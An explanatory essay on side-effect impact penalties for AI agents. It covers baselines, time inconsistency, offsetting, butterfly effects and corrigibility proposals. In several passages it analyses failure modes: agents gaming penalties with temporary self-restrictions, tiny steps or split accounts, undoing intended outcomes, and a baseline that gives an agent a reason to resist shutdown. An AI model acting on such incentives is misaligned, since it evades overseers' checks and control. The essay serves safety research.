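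Now suppose the chance to make Alice happier comes only after she is born. Presentists and necessitarians both count her welfare by then, so they pay the dollar. They refuse to choose a world without her, since that would now mean killing her. They end in world 3, 99 cents poorer but with a daughter whose life is much better, so they have not been money-pumped.

The difficulty comes before Alice exists, when presentists think world 3 at a cost of 99 cents is worse than world 1. They would like to accept the cent and stop at world 2, but they can predict that they won't. St Jules concludes that they should refuse the cent. If they are unsure whether the later offer will come, they should accept only if its probability is below 1%, because the expected cost of later paying a dollar is then less than the cent they gain.

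Harm minimisers who don't expect the later offer accept the cent, and find out afterwards that they were wrong. St Jules compares this bad luck to the ordinary errors anyone makes when choosing under uncertainty.

Ben Millwood objected in 2024 that a sensible ethical system should not behave like this. A presentist's view of the dollar changes just because time passes. If Alice's mother has just gone into labour, the presentist has to call the hospital to find out whether Alice has been born before deciding whether making her happier is worth anything. A dollar the parents paid ten years ago was a mistake if Alice is 8 now, but not if she is 12. Millwood also found it unreasonable to deliberately frustrate one's own future choices, as the parents do when they turn down a free cent to keep their later selves from spending a dollar. He admitted he had little argument for this beyond incredulity.

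St Jules replied that only presentists have the hospital problem. Necessitarians may change their minds when a child's identity is settled, but they have then learned something new. He thinks other theories also face the difficulty of frustrating one's later choices. In Derek Parfit's example, a driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if he predicts that the hitchhiker will pay him once they reach town. By then the hitchhiker has no selfish reason to pay, so he does better if he can bind himself in advance to do so.

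St Jules also describes a prospective parent who would rather have a child and make little effort than have no child, but would rather have no child than have one and make a great effort. Once the child existed, the parent would think the great effort was required. Knowing this, the parent stays childless. Only the parent misses out, and St Jules thinks that is the parent's own business.

This reply answers the charge of frustrating oneself fairly well. If Alice's parents refuse the cent, no child exists to complain, and they won't later have a daughter they want to spend a dollar on. The reply helps presentists much less, because the hospital problem remains. Alice's prospects are the same just before and just after her birth, but the presentist starts to count them only once she is born.

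### Sticking to a plan

Another approach is to make a plan and keep to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen each argued that rationality sometimes requires resolutely following an earlier plan, even when another action fits one's present preferences as well or better. Resolute parents would not pay 50 cents for the guarantee, because they could plan to refuse all three offers and then do so.

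Resoluteness looks less attractive after a birth. The parents could accept the cent to have Alice and resolve never to spend the dollar. Following that plan would mean denying their living daughter a much better life because of a decision they made before she existed. Bratman's version of resoluteness would probably not recommend this. He asks planners to consider how they will see the plan when it ends, and these parents would very likely regret having followed it.

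Philosophers also disagree about how far resoluteness should go. Gregory Kavka imagined a billionaire who will pay a million dollars tomorrow morning to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness. Gauthier and McClennen think someone who was right to adopt the plan to drink it should go through with it. Many others find that absurd, because the money has already been paid by the afternoon and drinking the toxin achieves nothing.

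Plans have a clearer use for people who accept Bader's view that worlds with different numbers of people cannot be ranked. Parents who accept it could reasonably pay 50 cents to move from world 1 to world 2, and later pay another 50 cents to move back. Each move is permissible because neither world is better, but after both moves the parents are back in world 1 and a dollar poorer. The encyclopedia gives a similar case from Broome, in which Abraham sets out to sacrifice Isaac and then turns back at the foot of the mountain. Obeying God and saving his son may be incommensurable, but turning back is definitely worse than never setting out, because setting out has already damaged Isaac's trust. If there is some pressure to keep to a plan once made, Abraham and the parents can avoid these losses.

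The drawback is that what one may do now depends on what one planned earlier. Thornley finds this kind of dependence implausible in the two-lever case.

### A robot that gives up going south

Agents with an impact penalty usually plan ahead, since they choose actions based on their total discounted reward. Stuart Armstrong nevertheless argued in 2020, using the example of a robot in a gridworld, that such agents become time-inconsistent under attainable utility penalties, which measure changes in how well an agent could pursue other goals.

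The robot earns *r* points the first time it stands on a blue button, eight steps away. Halfway along the direct route, a red button lies three steps to the south. The robot has no interest in the red button, but the penalty uses one other goal, worth *p* points, which is to stand on it. From *n* steps away, the robot could get $p\gamma^n$ from that goal. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, moving from *n* steps away to *m* steps away therefore has a penalty of

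$$p\,|\gamma^n - \gamma^m|$$

The robot and the blue button are each seven steps from the red button. On the direct route, the robot moves toward the red button for four steps, until it is three steps away, and then moves away from it for four. The penalties add up to $2p(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$. A second route takes 46 steps and goes as far as 30 steps from the red button, with total penalties of $2p(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{30})$.

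Armstrong then gives the robot a free extra action that makes it unable to move south for more than 30 turns. Suppose it chooses 31. The fastest way to the red button is now to go to the square above it, wait for the ban to end, and take three steps south, which takes 34 turns in total. Imposing the ban has a penalty of $p(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{34})$. After that, the robot can walk straight to the blue button without penalty, because the end of the ban gets closer at the same rate whether the robot walks or stands still.

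The table below compares the options for γ = 0.9, *r* = 150, *p* = 100 and a penalty weight of 1. It uses Armstrong's method of discounting the reward but adding up the penalties without a discount.

| Option | Discounted reward | Penalties | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct route | 64.57 | 50.14 | 14.43 |
| Long route | 1.18 | 87.18 | −86.00 |
| Ban, then direct route | 64.57 | 45.05 | 19.52 |

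The robot would give up as much as 5 points for the ban. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to want to steer towards the Sirens, but this robot would never choose to go south, even without the ban. It gives up the option only because having it increases the penalty for walking past the passage. Armstrong describes losses from time inconsistency as a money pump because the environment can extract reward from the agent without the agent gaining anything. The robot does get a lower penalty in exchange for its points, but its designers gain nothing because it still walks the same route to the same button.

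Armstrong states that the ban beats both routes and puts no condition on γ. But at γ = 0.99, the 31-turn ban has a penalty of 22.2 and the direct route only 7.6. The ban also does worse than the direct route at γ = 0.9 if we discount the penalties in the same way as the reward, since the direct route's penalties then total 32.0 and the ban's penalty is still 45.0.

The argument does work with a shorter ban. If the robot gives up moving south for just five turns, it has passed the turning by the time the ban ends, so the four steps towards the turning have no penalty. The total penalty, including the one for imposing the ban, is $p(\gamma^3 - \gamma^8)$, which is less than the penalties on the direct route for every γ between 0 and 1. With these numbers, the total is 29.9 at γ = 0.9 and 4.8 at γ = 0.99. Discounting the penalties doesn't change the result. The robot therefore does have the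 incentive, though the length of the ban matters more than the original example suggests.

The inaction and starting state baselines have the same problem. Both compare the robot with one that stays at the start, seven steps from the red button, so the penalty at *n* steps away is $p\,|\gamma^7 - \gamma^n|$. On the direct route these penalties add up to about 94 at γ = 0.9. The robot could avoid them all if it could arrange to always be at least seven turns from the red button.

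### Where the incentive comes from

Armstrong's follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), considers whether the inconsistency arises because the stepwise baseline resets at every turn or because calculating the penalty involves a search for the best the agent could do with its available actions. He concludes that the search is responsible.

He argues that a penalty that depends only on the environment, the present state and a baseline the agent cannot affect is just another reward for being in certain states. An agent that maximizes such a reward has no reason to restrict its later choices. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty also depends on the previous state, but rewards that depend on two successive states are common and cause no trouble. An attainable utility penalty also depends on which actions the agent can take, because removing an action can change the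 best available score.

In the chemical plant example, the penalty depends on the mass of waste, so disabling a valve that the controller never meant to open changes neither the waste nor the penalty. A penalty on how much waste the controller *could* release would give it a reason to disable the valve. Relative reachability also depends on which actions are available, because it involves a search over policies.

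Before Alice is born, the presentist parents give no weight to the valuation they will have afterwards, so when her birth changes who counts, their later preferences conflict with their earlier ones. The robot's plan, by contrast, already includes the penalties it will receive at each later step, measured from the baseline at that step, so a shifting baseline alone does not give it a reason to abandon the plan.

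Consistency of this kind doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The agent with the squared penalty can plan from the start to make a large change in 200 tiny steps, and never prefer a different plan along the way. Likewise, under the inaction baseline, an agent can take a vase off the belt while planning from the start to put it back.

### Losing an action or changing the state

Armstrong qualifies his diagnosis. Instead of removing "move south" from the list of actions, we can add states to the world in which moving south has the same effect as doing nothing. Because the list never changes, the penalty no longer depends on changes to it, and the robot counts as time-consistent. The robot puts its later self in one of these states but doesn't restrict which actions that self can choose.

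The robot will still give up points to become unable to turn south, whether we describe this as losing an ability or as moving to a state in which its southward motor is off. Armstrong concludes that maximizing a reward is not enough to make an agent time-consistent in practice.

Decision theorists have met this difficulty with preferences in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, one can make apparently irrational preferences fit expected utility theory by describing the outcomes in enough detail. Someone who would regret winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 can treat "nothing, with regret" as a different outcome from plain "nothing". If any such detail may count, almost any preferences fit the theory. One response is to limit which differences an agent may reasonably care about. Another is to stop using the theory to test whether preferences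 are rational and treat it as a way of organising an agent's beliefs and desires.

The second response doesn't help a designer much, because the robot still behaves oddly even if a theory describes its behaviour neatly. The first response requires the designer to decide when a lost ability should reduce the penalty. It must sometimes do so, because attainable utility penalties are meant to discourage agents from gaining too much power.

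Alexander Turner, who devised these penalties with his colleagues, agreed that the other baselines can also cause the inconsistency, but replied that the incentive is sometimes useful. If doing its task would make an agent better at many other things, the penalty gives it a reason to gain power in a narrower way. For example, a cleaning robot that needs to enter one locked office might ask for a key to that office rather than a master key. People would want this even if the single key took longer to cut.

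A lasting restriction like the single key leaves the robot less able to do damage. The five-turn ban does not, because it expires before the robot reaches the blue button, and the robot can then do everything it could have done without the ban. Turner's reply therefore defends the incentive when the agent remains weaker, but not when it gives up an ability just long enough to lower the penalty. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* also considers agents that the original agent might create, which a penalty tied to one agent's abilities may not cover.

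## Can any baseline separate side effects from the rest?

An agent can plan consistently and still do damage if its baseline already includes that damage. The simplest stepwise inaction baseline has this fault, because it misses effects that take time to appear.

Suppose an agent at the top of a tower drops a vase at step 1, and the vase hits the ground at step 4. After each action, the designer compares the vase's condition with a baseline, the condition it would be in if the agent had done nothing at that step. At step 1 the vase is falling but whole, and in the baseline it is whole in the agent's hands. At step 4 it breaks, but doing nothing at that step would not have saved it, so it is broken in the baseline too. The vase's condition matches the baseline at every step, so the agent receives no penalty.

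Inaction rollouts fix this. The designer predicts how the actual state and the baseline state would each develop if the agent did nothing from then on, and compares the predictions. After the drop, the prediction from the actual state ends with a broken vase and the prediction from the baseline state ends with a whole one, so the agent receives the penalty at step 1, when it lets go.

### Doors and red lights

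Rollouts penalize the agent for delayed harm when it takes the action that would cause the harm, but they give it no reason to prevent the harm afterwards. On AXRP, Krakovna illustrates this with an agent that must open the front door to go and buy something at a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock things over or burglars may get in, so people would want the agent to close the door.

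Suppose the shopping is worth 10 points and closing the door takes time worth half a point. The agent opens the door at step 1, can close it at step 2, and finishes at step 20. If the door stays open, the wind will break a vase that evening. Let the deviation be 1 at every step where the vase's predicted outcome differs from its outcome in the baseline.

| Baseline, with rollouts | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
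|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, counting only losses | 10 − β | 9.5 − β |
| Stepwise, counting gains and losses | 10 − β | 9.5 − 2β |
| Inaction since the start | 10 − 20β | 9.5 − β |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whatever it does next. Once the door is open, the baseline includes a broken vase, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. If the deviation measure also counts gains, saving the vase adds a second penalty. No value of β makes the agent close the door. Under the inaction baseline, the vase would be whole if the agent had stayed at home, so the agent closes the door whenever β is above about 0.03.

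In Krakovna's other 2020 example, a car drives along a straight road from A to B. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps its speed if the agent does nothing. There is a red light ahead and a pedestrian crossing the road. When the agent accelerates, the rollout predicts a collision, and the agent immediately receives a penalty for it. By the time the car reaches the light, the collision has become the default outcome, so the agent receives no further penalty for driving on.

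Tuning β does little to help here. Suppose reaching B is worth 10 points and the collision counts as a deviation of 20. If β is above 0.5, the agent never sets off, although a careful driver could make the trip without hurting anyone. If β is below 0.5, it sets off and runs the light, because stopping would delay it without removing the penalty it has already received. The inaction baseline does give the agent a reason to brake, because the pedestrian would be unhurt if the car had never left A.

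### Good and bad offsetting

An agent that closes the door or brakes at the light is offsetting, because it undoes something it did on the way to its goal. The agent that put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt was offsetting too, but it undid what its designers had asked for. Lindner and colleagues distinguish effects that are only instrumental to the task, such as the open door, from effects that are consequences of completing it, such as the safe vase. An agent should be willing to undo the instrumental effects and leave the consequences alone.

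None of the inaction baselines separates side effects from the agent's other effects. In the stepwise version, each new state becomes the default for the next step, so the agent has no reason to undo anything and ignores delayed harm once it is under way. The version that runs from the start gives the agent a reason to undo everything, so it may reverse its own achievements. The starting state baseline avoids both problems, since the vase on the belt was whole at the start, but it brings back interference.

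Krakovna's preferred solution is to use the inaction baseline and rely on the task reward to protect the agent's achievements, for example by rewarding every step on which the vase is safe. She thinks this division is fair because a task reward is supposed to describe what the agent should achieve, and the designer needn't use it to list everything the agent should avoid.

Where such a reward is not feasible, she suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a task reward. In the conveyor belt example, the agent earns its reward for removing the vase. The new baseline then contains a rescued vase, so putting it back counts as a departure from the baseline. In the door example, the agent earns nothing until it reaches the shop, so the baseline still contains a closed door when the agent has to decide whether to close it. This handles both cases, provided that rewards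 are rare and mark real achievements. Small rewards for progress, which are common in training, would reset the baseline far too often.

The reset also fails on an earlier test case from Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP. An agent builds a nuclear power plant, the plant pollutes, and people want the agent to clean up. If the agent earns its reward when the plant starts running, the baseline resets to a world that includes the polluting plant. The agent may receive a penalty at that point for the predicted pollution, but afterward it has no reason to remove any. Krakovna calls the reset a bit hacky and does not claim to know the right baseline.

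Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to relying on the task reward. One is that states in which the task is complete can still contain side effects. Suppose the agent earns 3 points for each step on which the vase is safe, and β is 1. If it can keep the vase safe only by leaving something else broken, at a penalty of 2 points per step, it still gains 3 − 2 = 1 point per step. A reward large enough to prevent bad offsetting may therefore also be large enough to outweigh the penalty for damage.

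They also point out that many tasks, such as trading or controlling a thermostat, have no moment of completion, because the agent earns reward bit by bit. Finally, an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off. This last objection depends on the reward stopping at shutdown. The incentive would be weaker if the designer could keep crediting the agent for a safe vase after switching it off. The first two objections are harder to answer, and Lindner and colleagues conclude that researchers need a new baseline that permits good offsetting and rules out bad offsetting.

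They suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what affects what. Everything downstream of the goal counts as a consequence of the task, which the agent must leave alone, and the agent may undo everything else. This works for the vase and the door but fails for the power plant, because the pollution and the electricity are both downstream of the running plant. To tell them apart, the agent has to know that people wanted the electricity and not the pollution, and a causal graph doesn't contain that information.

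Lindner and colleagues also criticize inaction rollouts, which assume that the agent freezes after its present action. Under this assumption, an agent that jumps over a puddle is penalized for the fall it would suffer if it didn't try to land. They propose instead predicting what the agent would do next under its current policy. In the door example, with only losses counted, an agent that will close the door would then receive no penalty for opening it, and an agent that will leave it open would receive the full β.

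That seemingly correct incentive disappears once the door is open, because any penalty for opening it is then in the past. Closing the door still takes time worth half a point, while walking away brings no new penalty, because the vase would also break if the agent stood still. An agent that reconsiders its plan at each step would therefore walk away, like Parfit's hitchhiker, who has no selfish reason to pay once he is in town. Repairing the rollouts thus brings back the time inconsistency of the previous section, unless the agent can commit, before opening the door, to closing it afterward.

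### Possible future tasks

In 2020 Krakovna and others approached the problem by asking why side effects matter. Their answer, as she explains it on AXRP, is that people may want to do other things in the same environment later. If nobody were ever going to use a room again, it wouldn't matter whether the agent broke a vase while crossing it, but someone may later want to put flowers in the vase. They therefore give the agent, on top of its task reward, a reward for how well it could carry out a range of possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some goal state.

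On its own, this extra reward would cause interference, because a person who eats the sushi makes every future task involving sushi impossible. To prevent this, the method adds an imaginary reference agent that has spent the present task following a baseline policy, which is a rule for what happens by default. The designer imagines both agents attempting each future task. The real agent collects the reward for a task only when both have reached the goal, so it has to wait if it gets there first.

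If outcomes are certain, the arithmetic is short. Let *n* be the number of steps the agent would need to reach the goal, and *n′* the number the reference agent would need. The agent's reward for that task is

$$\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')} = \min(\gamma^{n}, \gamma^{n'})$$

With γ = 0.9 and a flower task that the reference agent could finish in three steps, the real agent gets 0.9³, or about 0.73, if it could also finish in three. It gets 0 if it has broken the vase, and still gets 0.73 if it has moved the vase closer and would need only one step. If a task requires the sushi, the reference agent can never finish it, because it let the person eat the sushi. The real agent then gets 0 whatever it does, so it has no reason to touch the sushi.

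Krakovna and her co-authors proved that the method avoids interference in deterministic environments. Under the formula, no behaviour can earn more than $\gamma^{n'}$ on any future task. An agent that follows the baseline policy earns this maximum on every task, because it is always in the same state as the reference agent. So when there is no task reward, no policy earns more than the baseline policy.

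The method also turns out to be relative reachability in another form. The smaller of two numbers is the second minus any amount by which the second exceeds the first, so

$$\min(\gamma^{n}, \gamma^{n'}) = \gamma^{n'} - \max(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n},\, 0)$$

The agent cannot influence $\gamma^{n'}$. The remaining term is the loss of reachability, which relative reachability averages over all states. If every state is equally likely to be a future goal, an agent that maximizes this reward also minimizes the relative reachability penalty. Krakovna says she was reassured to arrive at nearly the same measure from a clear starting point, because her original formula had seemed rather ad hoc.

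So the method gives a reason for measuring lost options, but the designer still has to supply the baseline policy. It also behaves like relative reachability on the conveyor belt, where a discount of 0.99 was enough to make the agent put the vase back, so the task reward still has to prevent that.

Filan also pointed out that the test for interference specifies only which policy should be best when the agent has no task. It doesn't rank the other policies, and their order matters once a task gives the agent a reason to act. For example, a penalty of 0 for doing nothing and 1 for doing anything else would pass the test, even though it would penalize walking round a vase as much as smashing it. Krakovna agreed that the definition was incomplete.

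Interference can return when events are random and the designer simulates the reference agent's world separately. Suppose a person comes in and eats the sushi with a probability of 10%, and a future task needs the sushi. The person may turn up in one world and not in the other. If the agent does nothing, the sushi survives in both worlds with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent hides the sushi at the start, it is certain to survive in the agent's world, so it survives in both with a probability of 0.9. The agent therefore gains 0.09 by hiding the sushi.

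Krakovna's remedy is to make chance events turn out the same way in both worlds. In a simulation, the designer can do this by using the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its chance events, so that the person enters in both worlds or in neither. Doing nothing and hiding the sushi then earn 0.9 each, and destroying it earns 0. But nobody can set a seed for the real world, and she does not find this remedy satisfying.

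### When every action changes everything

Comparing two worlds with the same random events is harder when small actions have large effects. Lindner and colleagues point out that many real environments are chaotic, so if an agent crosses a room instead of standing still, countless details of the world soon differ, and the weather a year later may differ too. If the penalty counts all these differences, a large λ makes the agent do nothing. A small λ lets it act, but the penalty for knocking over a vase is lost among penalties for harmless disturbances.

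This matters most for what they call typical actions, such as moving about, which an agent needs for almost any task. If only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, had unpredictable effects, a penalty that discouraged them would do little harm. The problem also gets worse as agents improve. A system with a powerful model of physics can foresee more consequences of taking a step, so it receives a penalty for more of them. Making the agent worse at prediction would be a poor solution, since it needs to predict side effects to avoid them.

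One partial answer is to describe the world coarsely. On AXRP, Krakovna says the description should leave out as much as possible while keeping every difference that people care about. It might record whether a vase is red or green, but not where its molecules are. She hopes a household robot would learn such features while doing tasks for people. Lindner and colleagues see two limits. Some chaotic effects, such as a storm, are visible even in a coarse description. An advanced system may also refine its own description to predict better, which takes the choice of description away from the designer.

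They think comparing probabilities is more promising, an idea they take from Armstrong and Levinstein. If rain on a given day next year has a probability of 30% whether or not the agent crosses the room, then crossing the room has no impact on the weather, even though one particular future may turn out wet and the other dry. An agent that deliberately steered a hurricane towards a city would change the probabilities a great deal. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact measure that implemented this idea.

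Averaging over luck, however, can hide what the agent did, as the sushi example shows. Over 1,000 days, the person would come in and eat the sushi on 100. Suppose the agent stops the person on each of those days and destroys the sushi on 100 of the others. The sushi is still gone on 100 days in 1,000, as it would be if the agent had done nothing, so comparing only the probability that the sushi is gone shows no impact. To object to what the agent did, one has to ask what would have happened on each particular day, but in a chaotic world that makes every action appear to have an enormous impact.

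Krakovna sees a dilemma in butterfly effects, which are large consequences of tiny actions. An agent may learn to get its way through them if a penalty ignores them, but counting them gives the agent strange incentives. She tentatively thinks agents should not use butterfly effects even to bring about good outcomes, because people could not understand what the agent was doing. For example, if an agent served a voter apricots for breakfast in order to swing an election, its owner could not have guessed the reason. Training agents to act in ways people can follow might therefore remove some of the problem, but she admits that nobody has a good definition of butterfly effects.

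### When doing nothing is dangerous

All of these comparisons assume that the designer knows what the default is. Doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot, which just stands still, but for a car on a highway it means letting go of the wheel. Lindner and colleagues think this problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with letting go of the wheel at that step. A baseline of inaction from the start doesn't always help, because the agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

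A dangerous default distorts the penalty in a way that depends on the deviation measure. Suppose the baseline is a car crash, and the car can reach 100 states after careful driving, 90 of those after scraping a parked van, and only 10 of those 90 after the crash.

| What the agent does | Counting only losses | Counting gains and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Drives carefully | 0 | 0.9 |
| Scrapes the van | 0 | 0.8 |
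| Crashes | 0 | 0 |

A measure that counts only losses penalizes nothing, because nothing the agent does is worse than the default. A measure that also counts gains gives careful driving the largest penalty of the three. Designers could avoid both results by replacing the inaction baseline with a simple policy that experts know to be safe, such as slowing down and pulling over. Lindner and colleagues say writing such a policy can take a long time and is not always feasible, and they regard safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem.

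Other proposals replace the inaction baseline differently. The table shows how four of them apply to an AI system that takes the wheel from a human driver on a highway.

| Default | What happens in the baseline | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The system was never deployed | The human keeps driving | Someone has to predict the human, over a longer and longer period |
| The system takes no action | The car crashes | The default is worse than most of what the system might do |
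| The system follows a simple safe policy | The car slows down and pulls over | Someone has to write the policy |
| The system does what people expected | The car drives normally | People's expectations may be unclear or hard to collect |

The proposal to use people's expectations as the baseline comes from how people ordinarily use the word "impact". Under a stepwise inaction baseline, every other driver has a huge impact on you at each moment by not falling unconscious. If the baseline is a world in which they had all stayed at home, they have a huge impact by being in your way, since you could otherwise drive at 120 miles an hour. Neither result matches how people talk. You expect other drivers to drive normally, so they have hardly any impact on you when they do, but a driver who falls unconscious and causes a pile-up has a large one.

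This is a convincing description of ordinary speech, but it has two drawbacks as a baseline for a penalty. People can hold two expectations at once, for instance when someone's behaviour surprises them and they also feel they should have seen it coming. The baseline would also penalise an agent less if it had a bad reputation. If a robot has broken so many vases that its owners expect it to break the next one, breaking it would count as no impact.

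### What would happen and what should happen

In 2020, Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, asked Krakovna whether an impact measure should penalize departures from a good default but not from a terrible one. In some of her examples, the baseline is something that should happen, such as a person eating lunch, but in the red light example it is a car hitting a pedestrian.

Krakovna replied that a baseline is only meant to filter out what happens by default, not to specify what should happen. To specify that, a designer would usually need people's input about each environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid.

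Shimi was not quite satisfied, because killing someone by doing nothing seems different from doing nothing and killing nobody. A default in which someone dies might therefore deserve different treatment from one in which nobody does. Krakovna thought this intuition came partly from the word "killing", which suggests responsibility in a way that "someone dying while you are doing nothing" does not. If designers never deploy an agent and someone dies, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

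Shimi then suggested comparing both options at the red light with the present moment, when the pedestrian is alive. Under that comparison, hitting the pedestrian is a much larger change than braking. This baseline handles the example correctly, but another participant pointed out that it gives the agent a strong reason to resist being switched off. The agent is now running and could keep running, so letting people shut it down would count as a drastic change.

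Krakovna's answer is good as long as everyone agrees on what the agent's inaction would be. What would have happened under a given alternative is a question of fact, but the facts don't determine which alternative to use. At the red light, "what if the agent had done nothing?" has one answer if it means since the start of the trip and another if it means in the last second. A designer who picks the first because the pedestrian survives, or who picks pulling over as the default for a car on the highway, has already judged what should happen. Likewise, whether the doctor who followed the guidelines did harm depended on which treatment someone had chosen as the default.

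Krakovna is unsure that a good baseline exists. On AXRP, she says she expects the best possible impact measure to involve a change in the available options, but that it might well use a baseline nobody has thought of yet. Researchers may have to settle for a baseline that is not too bad in practice.

### Null actions for software agents

Programs that handle text, files and payments seem to avoid the worst of these problems, because a program can usually stop without causing a collision. Recent papers on such agents therefore tend to include a null action or a safe default in their definitions and build on it.

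Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, aims at agents that let people correct them and switch them off. The agent has five separate scores, with weights that put them in a strict order of priority. It should wait for human approval, keep its off-switch working, tell the truth, have little impact, and only then do its task. The impact score is

$$U_4 = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left| \mathbb{E}_{b}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{b'}[u_i] \right|$$

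Here the *u_i* are *k* side measures between 0 and 1, such as whether the power supply is intact. The agent is uncertain about the state of the world, so the score uses the agent's beliefs before (*b*) and after (*b′*) it acts. This extends the attainable utility penalty to agents that cannot see everything.

Nayebi defines the null action in this formula as leaving the world exactly as it is, which the agent cannot choose to do. The baseline is therefore the present state rather than what would happen if the agent did nothing. The difference hardly matters in a game with a single round, but in a restaurant, a person eating lunch would count against the agent, as under the starting state baseline. Comparing with the present also gave Shimi's version a reason to resist shutdown, though here the higher priority of waiting for approval is meant to override that reason.

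Nayebi proves that if the weights are far enough apart, every optimal policy in the single-round game waits for approval, preserves the switch, sends only true messages and minimizes the impact penalty before it pursues the task. A further theorem covers many rounds and agents that create other agents, and bounds the probability of a failure when the agent has learned its scores imperfectly. For many rounds, Nayebi also forbids any move that would cause a greater expected loss of human control than doing nothing, which is closer to a true inaction baseline. The proofs assume both null actions and show what follows if the impact score is right. They do not justify using the present state as the baseline.

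In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) also assume a baseline action that causes no loss. They acknowledge that specifying one can be difficult, though four choices of baseline gave similar results in their tests.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* gives more thought to the choice. Instead of one null action, it pairs each action that has side effects with its own safe default, the least committing step that still serves the same intention. For sending an email, the default is saving a draft. For executing a trade, it is a simulated trade, and for paying an invoice, it is preparing the payment for someone to approve. The price of an action *a* with the default *a*⁰ is

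$$c(a) = \rho(L^{a}) - \rho(L^{a^0})$$

where *L* is the loss at the end of the period and ρ turns an uncertain loss into a single number. If the price is negative, the agent pays nothing and receives no credit.

A contract fixes the list of defaults in advance because, according to the paper, an operator who could choose the default after seeing the price would choose whichever one made the price lowest. This is a good reason to fix the default early, and it applies to impact penalties too, but it doesn't support any particular default. The paper also states that the price is not unique. It depends on the default, what the agent is assumed to do afterwards, how risk is measured, the set of models of the environment, and which actions the contract groups together.

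Within such a group, the contract can base the price on the total exposure so far, such as the total sum paid out. Each action's price is then the amount by which it raises a function of that total, so the total price is the same whether the agent makes one large payment or a hundred small ones that add up to it. This prevents the agent from avoiding the penalty by moving in tiny steps, as it could with the squared penalty. The agent may still be able to avoid it by spreading its payments over several accounts if the contract doesn't group them together.

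The main guarantee is a probabilistic limit on the total impact of an agent's actions. Suppose an agent has a budget of 100 units, and upper estimates put the impacts of its next three actions at 40, 35 and 30. A gate allows the first two, which leaves 25 units, and then blocks the third, replaces it with its default, or asks a person. If there is at least a 95% chance that all the upper estimates hold, there is at least a 95% chance that the true impacts of the actions carried out add up to no more than 100.

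The guarantee limits only how much worse the agent's actions can be than their defaults, so it is weak when the defaults are bad. Suppose a client will lose 50 units if a warning does not reach them today. The agent sends a careless email that prevents this loss but leaks confidential information worth 30. Compared with the default of saving a draft, the email does 30 − 50 = −20 units of harm, so the agent receives no penalty for the leak. A careful email would have caused the client no loss, but the penalty ignores this because that email was not the default.
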